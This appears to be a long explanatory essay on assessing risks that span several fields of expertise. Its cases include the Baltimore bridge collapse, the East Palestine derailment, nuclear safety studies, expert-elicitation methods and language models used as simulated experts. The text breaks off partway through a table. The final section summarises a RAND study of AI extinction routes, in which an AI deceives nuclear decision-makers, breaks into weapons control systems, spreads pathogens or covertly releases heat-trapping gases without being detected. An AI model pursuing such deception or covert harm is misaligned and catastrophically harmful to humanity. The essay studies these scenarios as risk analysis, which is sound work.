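A pilot can judge where a drifting ship will go, but not whether a concrete pier will survive the impact. Engineers at the US Federal Highway Administration calculated that the pier could withstand a sideways force of about 2,500 tonnes. The investigators used a standard formula based on the ship's weight and speed to estimate that the *Dali* hit with more than four times that force.

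The bridge, owned by the Maryland Transportation Authority (MDTA), had survived a similar accident in 1980, when another container ship, the *Blue Nagoya*, lost its steering and hit the same pier. The fender around the pier stopped that ship, which displaced only about a tenth as much water as the *Dali*. The damaged fender was rebuilt to its original design. In May 2023, certified bridge inspectors rated the pier's protection as in place and functioning properly. There is no sign that they made a mistake. Their job was to check the condition of the protection, not to consider the size of the ships that now passed the bridge.

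A method for answering that question had existed since 1991. In 1980 a ship had brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people, and the NTSB had asked for better standards. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) later published a way to calculate how often a bridge is likely to collapse because a ship hits it. For each pier and type of ship, the calculation is roughly

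collapses per year = passages per year × P(ship goes off course) × P(ship hits the pier | off course) × P(pier collapses | hit) × protection factor

The protection factor is lower if artificial islands or other barriers shield the pier. The calculation applies the chain rule again and multiplies the result by the number of passages. It needs traffic data from the port, knowledge of how ships drift, and a structural engineer's estimate of the pier's strength, so no single specialist could supply every value.

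AASHTO's limit for an important bridge is a collapse frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. After the accident, the NTSB calculated a frequency of 0.0029 for the Key Bridge, or about 1 in 340, almost 30 times the limit. The bridge would also have failed the looser limit of 1 in 1,000 for ordinary bridges. Almost all of the risk came from the two piers beside the shipping channel. Ships made 3,775 recorded passages between those piers in 2023, so the risk per passage was roughly one in a million, small enough that a pilot could work in Baltimore for a whole career without noticing it.

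The calculation uses a general rate at which ships go off course for any reason, so the analyst doesn't need to know about loose wires. Using a general rate is sensible because power failures cause few of these accidents. Of 328 cases between 2002 and 2023 in which a large ocean-going ship hit a US bridge, the reports cited a loss of power or propulsion in only 15. Others cited wind, currents or bad manoeuvres, and about a quarter gave no known cause. An analyst could therefore have found the danger to the bridge without a specialist for every link in the chain of failures on the ship, which supports the weak version of the case for consultation.

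### Who should have done it

The MDTA was responsible for the bridge but had no legal duty to do the calculation. The FHWA requires it for new bridges. AASHTO recommended it for older ones in 1991 and again in 2009, but neither body could force their owners to do it. The MDTA would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the method, because it belonged to an AASHTO subcommittee responsible for bridge specifications that refer to the 2009 guide, and another Maryland agency had sat on the committee that developed the guide.

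People from both fields had discussed the problem at a meeting of Baltimore's harbour safety committee in March 2006. The pilots stressed the importance of protecting bridges, and the MDTA's representative said that the Key Bridge could not withstand a large ship. A state transport official pointed out that the area's bridges all predated the 1991 guide, so it did not apply to them. The subject stayed on the committee's agenda for years, but the NTSB found that nothing came of the discussions. The committee could only advise, and although its members knew there was a danger, nobody had the task of finding out how large it was.

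The MDTA rejects the criticism. It told CBS News that the collapse was the "sole fault of the Dali" and its owners and operators, and that the bridge complied with its federal permits. The bridge may well have complied, but the permits did not require the calculation. The NTSB also blames the ship first. It names the blackout from the loose wire as the probable cause and lists the bridge's lack of protection as contributing to the collapse and the deaths.

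The NTSB says only that the calculation would have given the MDTA the information to look for ways to reduce the risk, not that it would have saved the bridge. Speed limits or tug escorts could have started quickly, while new barriers would have taken years. A rough estimate suggests that barriers were worth considering. The replacement bridge will cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, so at 0.0029 collapses a year the expected loss is about $13 million to $15 million a year, without counting lives or the closure of the port. Eight large barriers for the Delaware Memorial Bridge cost about $90 million to $100 million. Similar protection in Baltimore could have paid for itself in about seven years if it had prevented every collapse. But costs differ a lot between bridges, and the new Key Bridge will be larger than the old one. The date of the calculation also matters, because one done in the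 1990s for the ships of that time would have found a lower risk.

In March 2025 the NTSB asked 30 owners to do the calculation for 68 other bridges. By November, 13 owners had finished, and five of them had at least one bridge above the limit. The MDTA was one of the five. A consultant it hired after the Key Bridge fell found that both spans of its Chesapeake Bay crossing exceeded the limit.

### The people on the bridge

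A structural engineer who knows that the pier will fail still can't tell who will be on the road above it. The investigators reconstructed this last link in the chain from phone call times, vehicle positions and the road crew's contract. The pilot's warning went through a dispatcher and the MDTA's duty officer to the police at each end of the bridge, who stopped the traffic with 48 seconds to spare. The NTSB credits everyone in that sequence with preventing more deaths.

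Seven road workers were sitting in their vehicles on a break, and an inspector was walking along the bridge. The inspector had exchanged phone numbers with the police and the crew, but the police did not call him. One officer planned to drive out and warn the workers once a colleague arrived to relieve him. If someone had phoned when the police received their order, the workers would have had 89 seconds before the collapse. To reach safety in that time, the farthest vehicles would have had to leave immediately and average 36 km/h over about 890 metres. The NTSB says the workers may have had enough time.

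The road crew's contract required a phone or a radio, so the inspector's phone apparently satisfied it. The police knew about the ship and the crew knew how to leave the bridge, but they had no agreed procedure for the police to warn the crew.

### The tank cars at East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed, and the train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The Allegheny Front's *5 takeaways from the NTSB investigation of Ohio train derailment* reports that 38 cars left the track, 11 of them with hazardous cargo, and that 2,000 people had to evacuate. Five tank cars carried vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas that railways transport as a liquid under pressure. The derailment did not break these cars open, but a fire heated four of them, according to a summary of the NTSB's findings by AIHA (2024), an association of workplace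 health specialists.

Norfolk Southern and its contractors feared that the vinyl chloride would *polymerise*, meaning that its small molecules would join into long chains, as they do when factories make PVC plastic. The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up, so in a closed tank it could run out of control and raise the pressure until the tank exploded. To prevent this, the railroad proposed a *vent and burn*, in which a crew uses explosives to open the tanks and then burns what comes out. Ohio's governor and the local fire chief approved the plan. On 6 February the crew opened all five cars, and a large plume of black smoke rose over the town.

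A fire outside a tank car also heats it, so a hot tank alone is not evidence of polymerisation. A chemist would look at how the temperature changes after the flames have died down. A tank heated only by a fire should level off and cool, whereas one with a runaway reaction inside should heat up faster and faster. In its report, quoted in ACSH's *Norfolk Southern Really Screwed Up The East Palestine Train Derailment*, the NTSB says that the temperature trends at the scene gave no sign of polymerisation and that examinations after the accident confirmed this. It adds that the vinyl chloride stayed in a stabilised environment, where the reaction could not happen, until the explosives opened the tanks.

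The examinations came too late to inform the decision, but the temperatures and the right expertise were available at the time. The company that had made the vinyl chloride did not think venting was necessary. Marquette (2024) reports in *Decision to vent, burn toxic chemical in East Palestine lacked key info* that nobody passed this opinion on to the incident commander, the local official in charge of the response. According to the NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), the commander based the decision on incomplete and misleading information from Norfolk Southern's officials and contractors. The NTSB concluded that the vent and burn was not needed to keep a tank car from failing.

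Norfolk Southern has said that it endorses the NTSB's policy recommendations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB identifies key safety issues in Norfolk Southern’s Ohio derailment*, but the railroad still defends the decision to vent and burn. Inside Climate News' *NTSB Says Norfolk Southern Threatened Staff* quotes its claim that this was "the only option to protect the community". The same article describes a bitter dispute between the NTSB and the railroad over the railroad's conduct during the investigation.

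The best case for the railroad is that an unnecessary burn would pollute the town, while an explosion could kill people. If an explosion would have been 20 times as bad as the burn, the burn was the better choice at any probability of explosion above 5%, and a cautious commander might reasonably have chosen it without being sure that the reaction had started. But this argument makes the manufacturer's opinion more important, because the choice depended on whether the probability was nearer 20% or nearer zero. The vent and burn also wasn't the only option, since responders could have left the tanks alone and kept taking their temperature.

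If the manufacturer's opinion had reached the commander, he would still have had a hard choice between it and the judgment of contractors who deal with derailed tank cars for a living. Even as a layperson in chemistry, he could have asked each side how the temperatures should change next if it was right, then monitored them for as long as he thought it safe to wait.

### Expertise not sought and expertise not passed on

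In Baltimore, the pilots and the bridge's owner had told each other that large ships were a danger, but the owner hired no one to calculate the risk. In East Palestine, people with the right knowledge had reached an answer that the NTSB later found to be correct, but the person who needed it never received it.

The two failures need different remedies. When nobody has sought the expertise, it helps to list the interfaces between fields and make a named person responsible for each one. The FHWA's rule for new bridges does this by requiring the designer to account for ship collisions. A similar rule would have done little at East Palestine, where the experts had already been found. The commander there needed to hear from the manufacturer directly, but he got his information through the railroad and its contractors, who were recommending their own plan. People recommending a plan can easily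 leave out an objection when they summarize what others have said.

An outsider will usually find it easier to notice that nobody has sought expertise than that the expertise sought was incomplete. Anyone who had asked to see the Key Bridge's collapse calculation would have learned that none existed. The commander at East Palestine had a technical explanation and a recommendation from people with relevant experience, so nothing was obviously missing. He could have discovered the gap by asking who had made the chemical and whether anyone disagreed with the plan. Emergency responders rarely have time to collect written objections the way an NTSB working group does, but a commander can put the specialists on one phone call and ask each for their own conclusion.

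## Questioning experts about accidents that have not happened

The engineers who searched the *Dali* could pull out a wire and see the lights go off, but someone estimating how likely a reactor is to melt down has no wreckage to test and must get many of the numbers by asking people who know how the parts behave. Nuclear safety analysts have been developing ways to do this since the 1970s. They have to decide how to combine the experts' answers as well as whom to ask, because different ways of combining the same answers can produce very different overall estimates.

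### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next, with a fork at each safeguard. A fault tree, like the one in the experiment about the car that wouldn't start, works backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

Suppose a power plant loses its connection to the grid about once in ten years. Backup generators should then take over. If they don't, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor until its batteries run out, and by then someone may have restored the grid. With invented probabilities, the event tree has four endings:

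| Backup power | Steam-driven pump | Grid restored in time | Ending | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.0997 |
| Fails (0.003) | Works (0.9) | Yes (0.8) | Safe | 0.000216 |
| Fails (0.003) | Works (0.9) | No (0.2) | Core melts | 0.000054 |
| Fails (0.003) | Fails (0.1) | Too late to help | Core melts | 0.000030 |

Each row is a causal chain, and the analyst multiplies the numbers in it. Adding the results of the last two rows gives 0.000084 core melts a year, or about one every 12,000 years.

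The figure of 0.003 for backup power comes from a fault tree. The plant has no backup power if the switchgear fails *or* if both generators fail. Suppose the switchgear fails 1 time in 1,000. The first generator fails 2 times in 100, and when it does, the second fails 1 time in 10, because the same cause can disable both. We multiply probabilities joined by "and" and, when they are small, add those joined by "or", so the total is 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.003.

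These trees make it easy to divide the work. An electrical engineer can fill in the fault tree without knowing anything about steam pumps, and someone at the grid company can estimate how long repairs take. But every fork is a yes or a no, while a real valve may only leak and a fire may be large or small. A full tree for a reactor could also have billions of paths, so someone has to decide which to leave out.

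### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, commissioned the first full study of this kind. No reactor of the type in commercial use had ever melted, so the study had no accident record to count from. A 1957 government study had estimated how bad an accident could be but not how likely one was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, an AEC official, who asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

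Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The study lists organisations with different specialities. Boeing worked on fault trees, a Battelle laboratory studied molten fuel, Lawrence Livermore modelled the weather that would carry the radioactivity, and Brookhaven worked on health effects. The team used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. It then combined the possible releases with weather and population data in 140,000 ways.

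The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, it estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards, the same as the chance of a meteorite striking an American city. This comparison made the study famous and drew much of the criticism.

### What the Lewis review found

The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Its members included earlier critics, earlier defenders and people who had not taken part in the argument. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study claimed that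 this probability was accurate to within a factor of 5, but they were sure it was much less certain than that.

Their best example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. The study wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion tries. If one failure in a hundred took out all of them, the figure would be one in a million. The study had no good way to choose between these, so it took the geometric mean:

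√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The study combined two estimates, one in a million and one in a trillion, by taking their geometric mean, which is one in a billion. Their ordinary average is about one in two million, some 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Nobody had any reason to think the true figure lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and the lower estimate was absurd because it assumed there would be no common-cause failures. The reviewers thought the study should have given a range instead of a single number.

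The effect on the whole shutdown system was probably smaller than a factor of 500. NRC staff later made a separate estimate from one German case in which a test had found such a system not working. That one failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure probability four or five times higher than the study's.

The reviewers were much less critical of expert opinion. They pointed out that racecourse betting odds are only opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over time. In the reactor study, experienced engineers had judged individual steps of a kind they knew rather than guessing the overall probability of a core melt, and the reviewers considered this necessary and reasonable. They wanted extra caution where nobody had any experience, as with a burst reactor pressure vessel. Their position is close to the weak version of the case for consultation, with a warning about links in the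 causal chain that have no real specialists.

One of the less certain steps in the analysis was medical. The number of early deaths depends on the radiation dose that kills half the people who receive it. The study put this at 510 rads (an older unit of dose) for people who get careful hospital treatment. With only minimal treatment, the figure would be 340 rads, and about three times as many people would die. Lewis and colleagues accepted 510 rads as a reasonable estimate, though other experts' figures ranged from 400 to 600. But the study had assumed that hospitals across the country would take in the victims, and the reviewers noted that nobody had properly planned for this. The death toll would therefore depend on the availability of hospital beds as well as on radiation biology.

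The review also criticised how outsiders had checked the study. The calculations were so hard to follow that other specialists struggled to find errors in them. Good comments got lost among bad ones, and some NRC staff had become so defensive that the reviewers described a "siege mentality".

Nobody can prove that an event tree is complete. The group disagreed about how much this mattered. Some members concluded that missing accident paths would raise the total risk by a small factor at most, while others had a nagging feeling that an important omission would turn up. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever show that the risk from such a complicated machine was far below the upper limit already set by experience.

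In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, according to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The electric power industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study understated the risk by a factor of less than 4, if at all, and more likely overstated it.

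Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This doesn't settle who was right, because if American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's own figure implied a 2.5% chance of at least one melt, and the top of its range about 12%. The type of accident is more informative. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had listed small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, and the Lewis review had criticized the NRC for giving them too little attention. So the tree had been useful for finding weak points even though its total was unreliable.

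### A panel for each part of the accident

The NRC published its next major study, NUREG-1150, in 1990. According to the NRC, the study traced possible accidents at five plants from core damage to harm beyond the plant site. For the most uncertain questions, the project set up separate panels of experts with differing views, trained them to give probabilities and recorded their reasons.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, one panel considered six issues about events inside the reactor vessel, including whether the heat would break a cooling pipe before the molten core broke through the vessel. The order matters because if the pipe breaks first, the pressure drops before the core pours out. If the vessel breaks first, the pressure can spray molten fuel into the containment building and rapidly heat the air there.

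A different panel estimated how much radioactive material would escape. NRC lists the eight issues it considered, including the release during that kind of sudden heating and iodine rising from pools of water late in the accident. Another panel considered the loads on the containment building, and a further panel considered how the structure would respond. Gorham, Murfin and Amos report that last panel's answers. An expert on concrete doesn't have to know where the pressure comes from, as long as someone says how high it gets and how fast it rises.

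This arrangement closely follows the links and interfaces of the causal chain, but it was expensive. According to NRC, the project's own staff served as the panel for some issues in the first stage of the accident. This is a sensible way to save money if the staff know the subject. Because the project chose the panels' questions, the panels gave limited protection against a branch missing from the analysis.

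### Who owns the combined answer

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore and EPRI each conducted a large study that used expert opinion to estimate earthquake hazards at American nuclear sites, and their results differed widely. The seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee spent several years finding out why. Its most important conclusion, which the NRC published in 1997, was that such differences came from the procedure rather than the science.

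Suppose four experts put the chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 100,000 a year and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 4,800, which is 20 times the median. Someone could choose either the average or the median without knowing any geology. It is better to find out what the fifth expert knows or has misunderstood, and the committee's procedure serves largely to ensure that someone does.

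The procedure has four levels, and a sponsor chooses one according to how much is at stake and how much the experts disagree.

| Level | Who judges the evidence | How they hear from other experts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One small team | By reading published work | Two facilities at Idaho National Laboratory |
| 2 | One small team | By contacting them individually | NRC study of how local soil alters shaking |
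| 3 | One team | At workshops, where experts question each other | Hanford nuclear site, Washington State |
| 4 | Several evaluators, each with a separate assessment | At workshops, with a facilitator who combines the assessments | Yucca Mountain, Nevada |

NRC dates the Level 2 example to 2021. EPRI also mentions PEGASOS, a Level 4 study for four nuclear plants in Switzerland. USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) collected the lessons of the larger studies done by then, and Ake, Munson and colleagues updated the official guidance in 2018.

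At every level the procedure separates four roles. A *resource expert* knows a set of data or a method and explains it neutrally, including its faults. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, usually their own. An *evaluator* weighs the competing models and, according to the NRC's glossary, is expected to question the proponents and challenge their conclusions. An *integrator* then builds a probability distribution that represents the whole range of views the evidence can support. One person can take more than one role but has to be clear about which one they are filling at the time.

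Separating the roles of proponent and judge is a good answer to the worry that specialists become attached to their own theories. A scientist who has defended a model for 20 years is a useful proponent, because few others will argue for it as well, but would be a poor judge of its rivals.

The integrator, or the team at the lower levels, has to take responsibility for the result. They must be able to defend the weight they gave each model to independent reviewers who follow the project from the start, and they can't say that they only averaged what the experts told them. Otherwise, each specialist can be right about one part while nobody is responsible for the total, as happened on the harbour safety committee in Baltimore. This responsibility also matters later, when someone finds a new fault line and needs to know whom to ask.

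The danger is that one person's outlook then affects the whole answer. The reviewers are there partly to catch this, and at Level 4 the separate assessments make it easier to see. The experts in a seismic study also use roughly the same technical language, which helps. An integrator for a chain that runs from virology to food supplies would find it much harder to challenge the proponents.

### Scoring the experts

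The mathematician Roger Cooke thinks analysts should test experts. In his *classical model*, a form of structured expert judgement, experts answer the questions the analyst needs answered, along with questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which the test results can count against.

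For each question, the expert gives three values. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, and over many questions a well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in them. Call these expected shares p and the actual shares s. The mismatch between them is

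I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where an empty range adds nothing. With N questions, the calibration score is

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Here χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which approximately describes how large the mismatch gets by luck alone. The score is therefore the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. For ten questions it works out like this:

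| True values in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 |

For the first row, the mismatch is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and chance alone produces a value at least that large 83% of the time. Eight of the ten true values fell outside the last expert's ranges, when only one should have. None fell outside the second expert's ranges, probably because those ranges were too wide.

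Cooke discourages very wide ranges with a second score, for information. For a single question it is

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where r is the share of all the plausible values that each range takes up. The analyst sets the limits of the plausible values a little beyond the span of all the experts' answers, and averages the score over the questions. Suppose the plausible values run evenly from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04.

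The expert's weight is then

weight = calibration × information, if calibration is above a cutoff, and otherwise 0

The analyst divides each weight by the total and uses the results to average the experts' distributions. Calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because calibration scores vary over many powers of ten. An expert with wide ranges who scores 0.83 on calibration and 0.04 on information gets about 5,000 times the weight of an expert with narrow ranges who scores 0.000005 and 1.15. The cutoff then removes the second expert altogether.

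With only ten questions, though, a poorly calibrated expert can still pass. The third expert's 90% ranges missed four times out of ten, but the expert's score of 0.10 would pass a cutoff of 0.05. The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If one unusually wet year determines the answers to five questions about floods, the formula counts one surprise as five. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

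### Does the scoring help?

The obvious alternative to weighting experts by performance is to weight them equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two methods in 33 studies done for paying clients between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weighting did better in all but one. But the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results, so performance weighting was likely to look good.

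Cross-validation is the fairer test, because it sets the weights using some of the questions and tests them on the rest. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about one time in a thousand.

The size of performance weighting's advantage depends on how much one values calibration relative to informativeness. On the new questions, its calibration score was about three quarters that of equal weighting, but its distributions were about twice as informative. It came out ahead because the comparison multiplied the two scores. Equal weighting tends to give a wide distribution, and the true value rarely falls outside it. An analyst could reasonably prefer that for a link where a surprise would be very harmful.

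Researchers have argued about this since at least 2008, when the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether the advantage of Cooke's method holds for questions other than those used to set the weights. His sample was small, and later work with more studies has mostly favoured the method, though Cooke and his colleagues did much of that work. Critics have also asked whether doing well on one set of questions reflects a lasting skill.

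The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any particular way of weighting them. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. To find out whether their own experts are accurate, analysts need to ask them some questions with known answers.

The questions used to test experts' judgement have to resemble the real ones. A hydrologist's answers about last year's river levels are some guide to their judgement of next year's, but a weaker guide to their judgement of a flood that would be the largest in a thousand years. It is hard to think of even ten good test questions for the collapse of governments after a worldwide famine.

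### Delphi and its relatives

The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does not test the experts. Each expert separately gives estimates and the reasons for them. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually two or three times. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind without embarrassment.

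Other procedures let the experts talk to each other. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group and then revise them privately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this protocol with a four-step question meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. In the Sheffield method (SHELF), a facilitator helps the group agree on one probability distribution. According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, the guidelines of Europe's food safety authority cover Cooke's model, Delphi and SHELF without settling on one.

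Discussion is the best way to discover that two experts understood a question differently or that one of them has seen better data. Cooke's scores would only show that one of them did badly. But a group can agree after discussion without getting closer to the truth, and then nothing in a Delphi study reveals the mistake. The methods combine well, since experts can discuss the evidence, answer privately and also take a test.

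### When not to ask

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many expert elicitations, warns against using them as a cheap replacement for research. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) points out that on some topics no expert knows enough to make an informed prediction. A careful elicitation on such a topic will still produce a number that looks just like the ones from hydrologists.

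He also thinks words alone are not good enough for describing uncertainty. This is especially true in a long chain. If six specialists each call their link "likely", the whole chain has a probability of about 5% if they mean 60%, and 53% if they mean 90%.

Combining experts' estimates doesn't always make sense either. Suppose half of them think a reactor building will crack and slowly leak, and the other half think it will burst. Averaging their pressures would describe a failure that neither group expects. It would be better to carry both theories through the rest of the chain and see whether the choice between them changes the result. Morgan wants people to question experts only after using the best available research, and only if that still leaves too little knowledge for a decision that can't wait. By this standard, TEPCO's wave was a fair subject for experts, but commissioning more studies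 didn't justify leaving the basement as it was.

### Language models as substitute experts

All of these methods take a lot of specialists' time. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and a large risk model may need hundreds of estimates. So several research groups have tried using language models in place of the experts.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the same questions about ransomware to human experts and to simulated ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, and always within 15%. But the simulated experts varied less among themselves and expressed uncertainty less consistently. The humans thought the risk would rise steadily as the attackers' AI became more capable, while the simulated experts' answers sometimes implied it would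 fall.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Scalable Delphi*. They gave one language model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The model gave an estimate with reasons in each role, summarised the responses anonymously, and then revised its estimate in each role. The main panels used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both older than the best models now available.

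Lorenz and Fritz first used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panels to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The two main panels were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the estimates became useless on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels had evidently been using what they knew about each system. This is a fairly easy test because most of the answers lie between numbers the panels can already see. The panels' stated ranges were much worse than their estimates, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

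They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, about malware, two human panels had differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of the first panel, so it disagreed with the second. In another, about melting ice sheets, both models put the rise in sea level by 2050 under strong warming at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' figure of 120. Adding more recent observations lowered GPT-5.1's estimates further. Nobody knows yet whether the humans or the models are closer, and agreement with humans can't show that a model is right when the humans are guessing.

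The third study best shows the danger of a misread question. According to the information sheet, 30% of ransomware victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by those who paid. The models came from two different companies and played quite different characters, but in each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000 instead. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median.

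Giving a model different roles does little to make its errors independent. In the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by only 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after the summary, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. A reader who saw the five final answers would mistake what was mostly the similarity of one model's outputs for a strong consensus among experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round answers and the gap between models to judge how uncertain an estimate is.

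This matters even more when the same model judges every link in the chain, because its errors multiply instead of partly cancelling, as a single analyst's would. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, tended to give higher figures than GPT-5.1 whenever a question went far beyond the known data, whether about numbers of attackers or sizes of ransoms. A better model would make smaller errors, but they would still all come from one model.

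Some of this can be fixed. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better, while extra reasoning didn't always help. It recommends always adjusting a model's ranges using at least 15 questions with known answers, for each model and each subject. This is close to what Cooke asks of humans, but much easier to arrange, since a model can readily be given another hundred test questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, treats simulated experts as a possible replacement or supplement for scarce human ones, but describes their calibration against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

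For now, language models are probably most useful before an analyst consults human experts. The ransom question would eventually have confused some humans too, and a simulated panel revealed its ambiguity at almost no cost. Models can also estimate the many links that hardly affect the total and show which ones matter more. For links that are uncertain and strongly affect the total, the analyst should still pay specialists and get their answers before showing them the model's.

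## AI catastrophe scenarios that pass through biology, weapons and infrastructure

In most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity, only the first step or two fall within computer science. The AI, or someone using it, then has to get hold of weapons, a disease or the systems that supply power and water, and each of these has its own specialists. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation traced three such scenarios to the end to assess whether anyone would survive.

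### RAND's three routes

Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the project. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and defined extinction as the death of every human being.

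The team consisted of a scientist (Vermeer), an engineer and a mathematician. Lathrop and Moon had some relevant experience from an earlier assessment of catastrophic risks that RAND (2024) did for the US government. Each hazard in that assessment had its own authors, and Lathrop worked on AI and Moon on nuclear war. In an account of the new study, Vermeer doesn't name any virologist, weapons designer or climate scientist the team consulted.

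On the nuclear route, an AI would first have to cause a war, and the war would then have to kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, gives three ways the war could start. A government could build AI into its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could break into the control systems. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the team thought that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", but that building AI into launch decisions or an AI breaking into the control systems could change that.

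The team rejected the nuclear route mainly on physical grounds. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads are too few to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would throw up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, said much the same in a discussion reported in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. But he added that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it wanted to, so the finding applies only to the weapons that exist now.

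Extinction by disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely. The decisive link is whether remote communities could stay cut off for long enough, which someone who has run a quarantine on an island might judge better than a virologist.

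The third route was deliberately heating the planet. The team thought people would survive ordinary climate change, even if AI sped it up, by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic humanity makes in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental. The route works only if the factories are few enough to hide and the gases go undetected for long enough. A chemical engineer could estimate how many factories it would take, and an atmospheric chemist how soon monitoring stations would detect the gases.

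The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. The table adds the specialists who could judge each.

| What the AI would need | Who could judge whether it has it |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | AI researchers, as far as anyone can |
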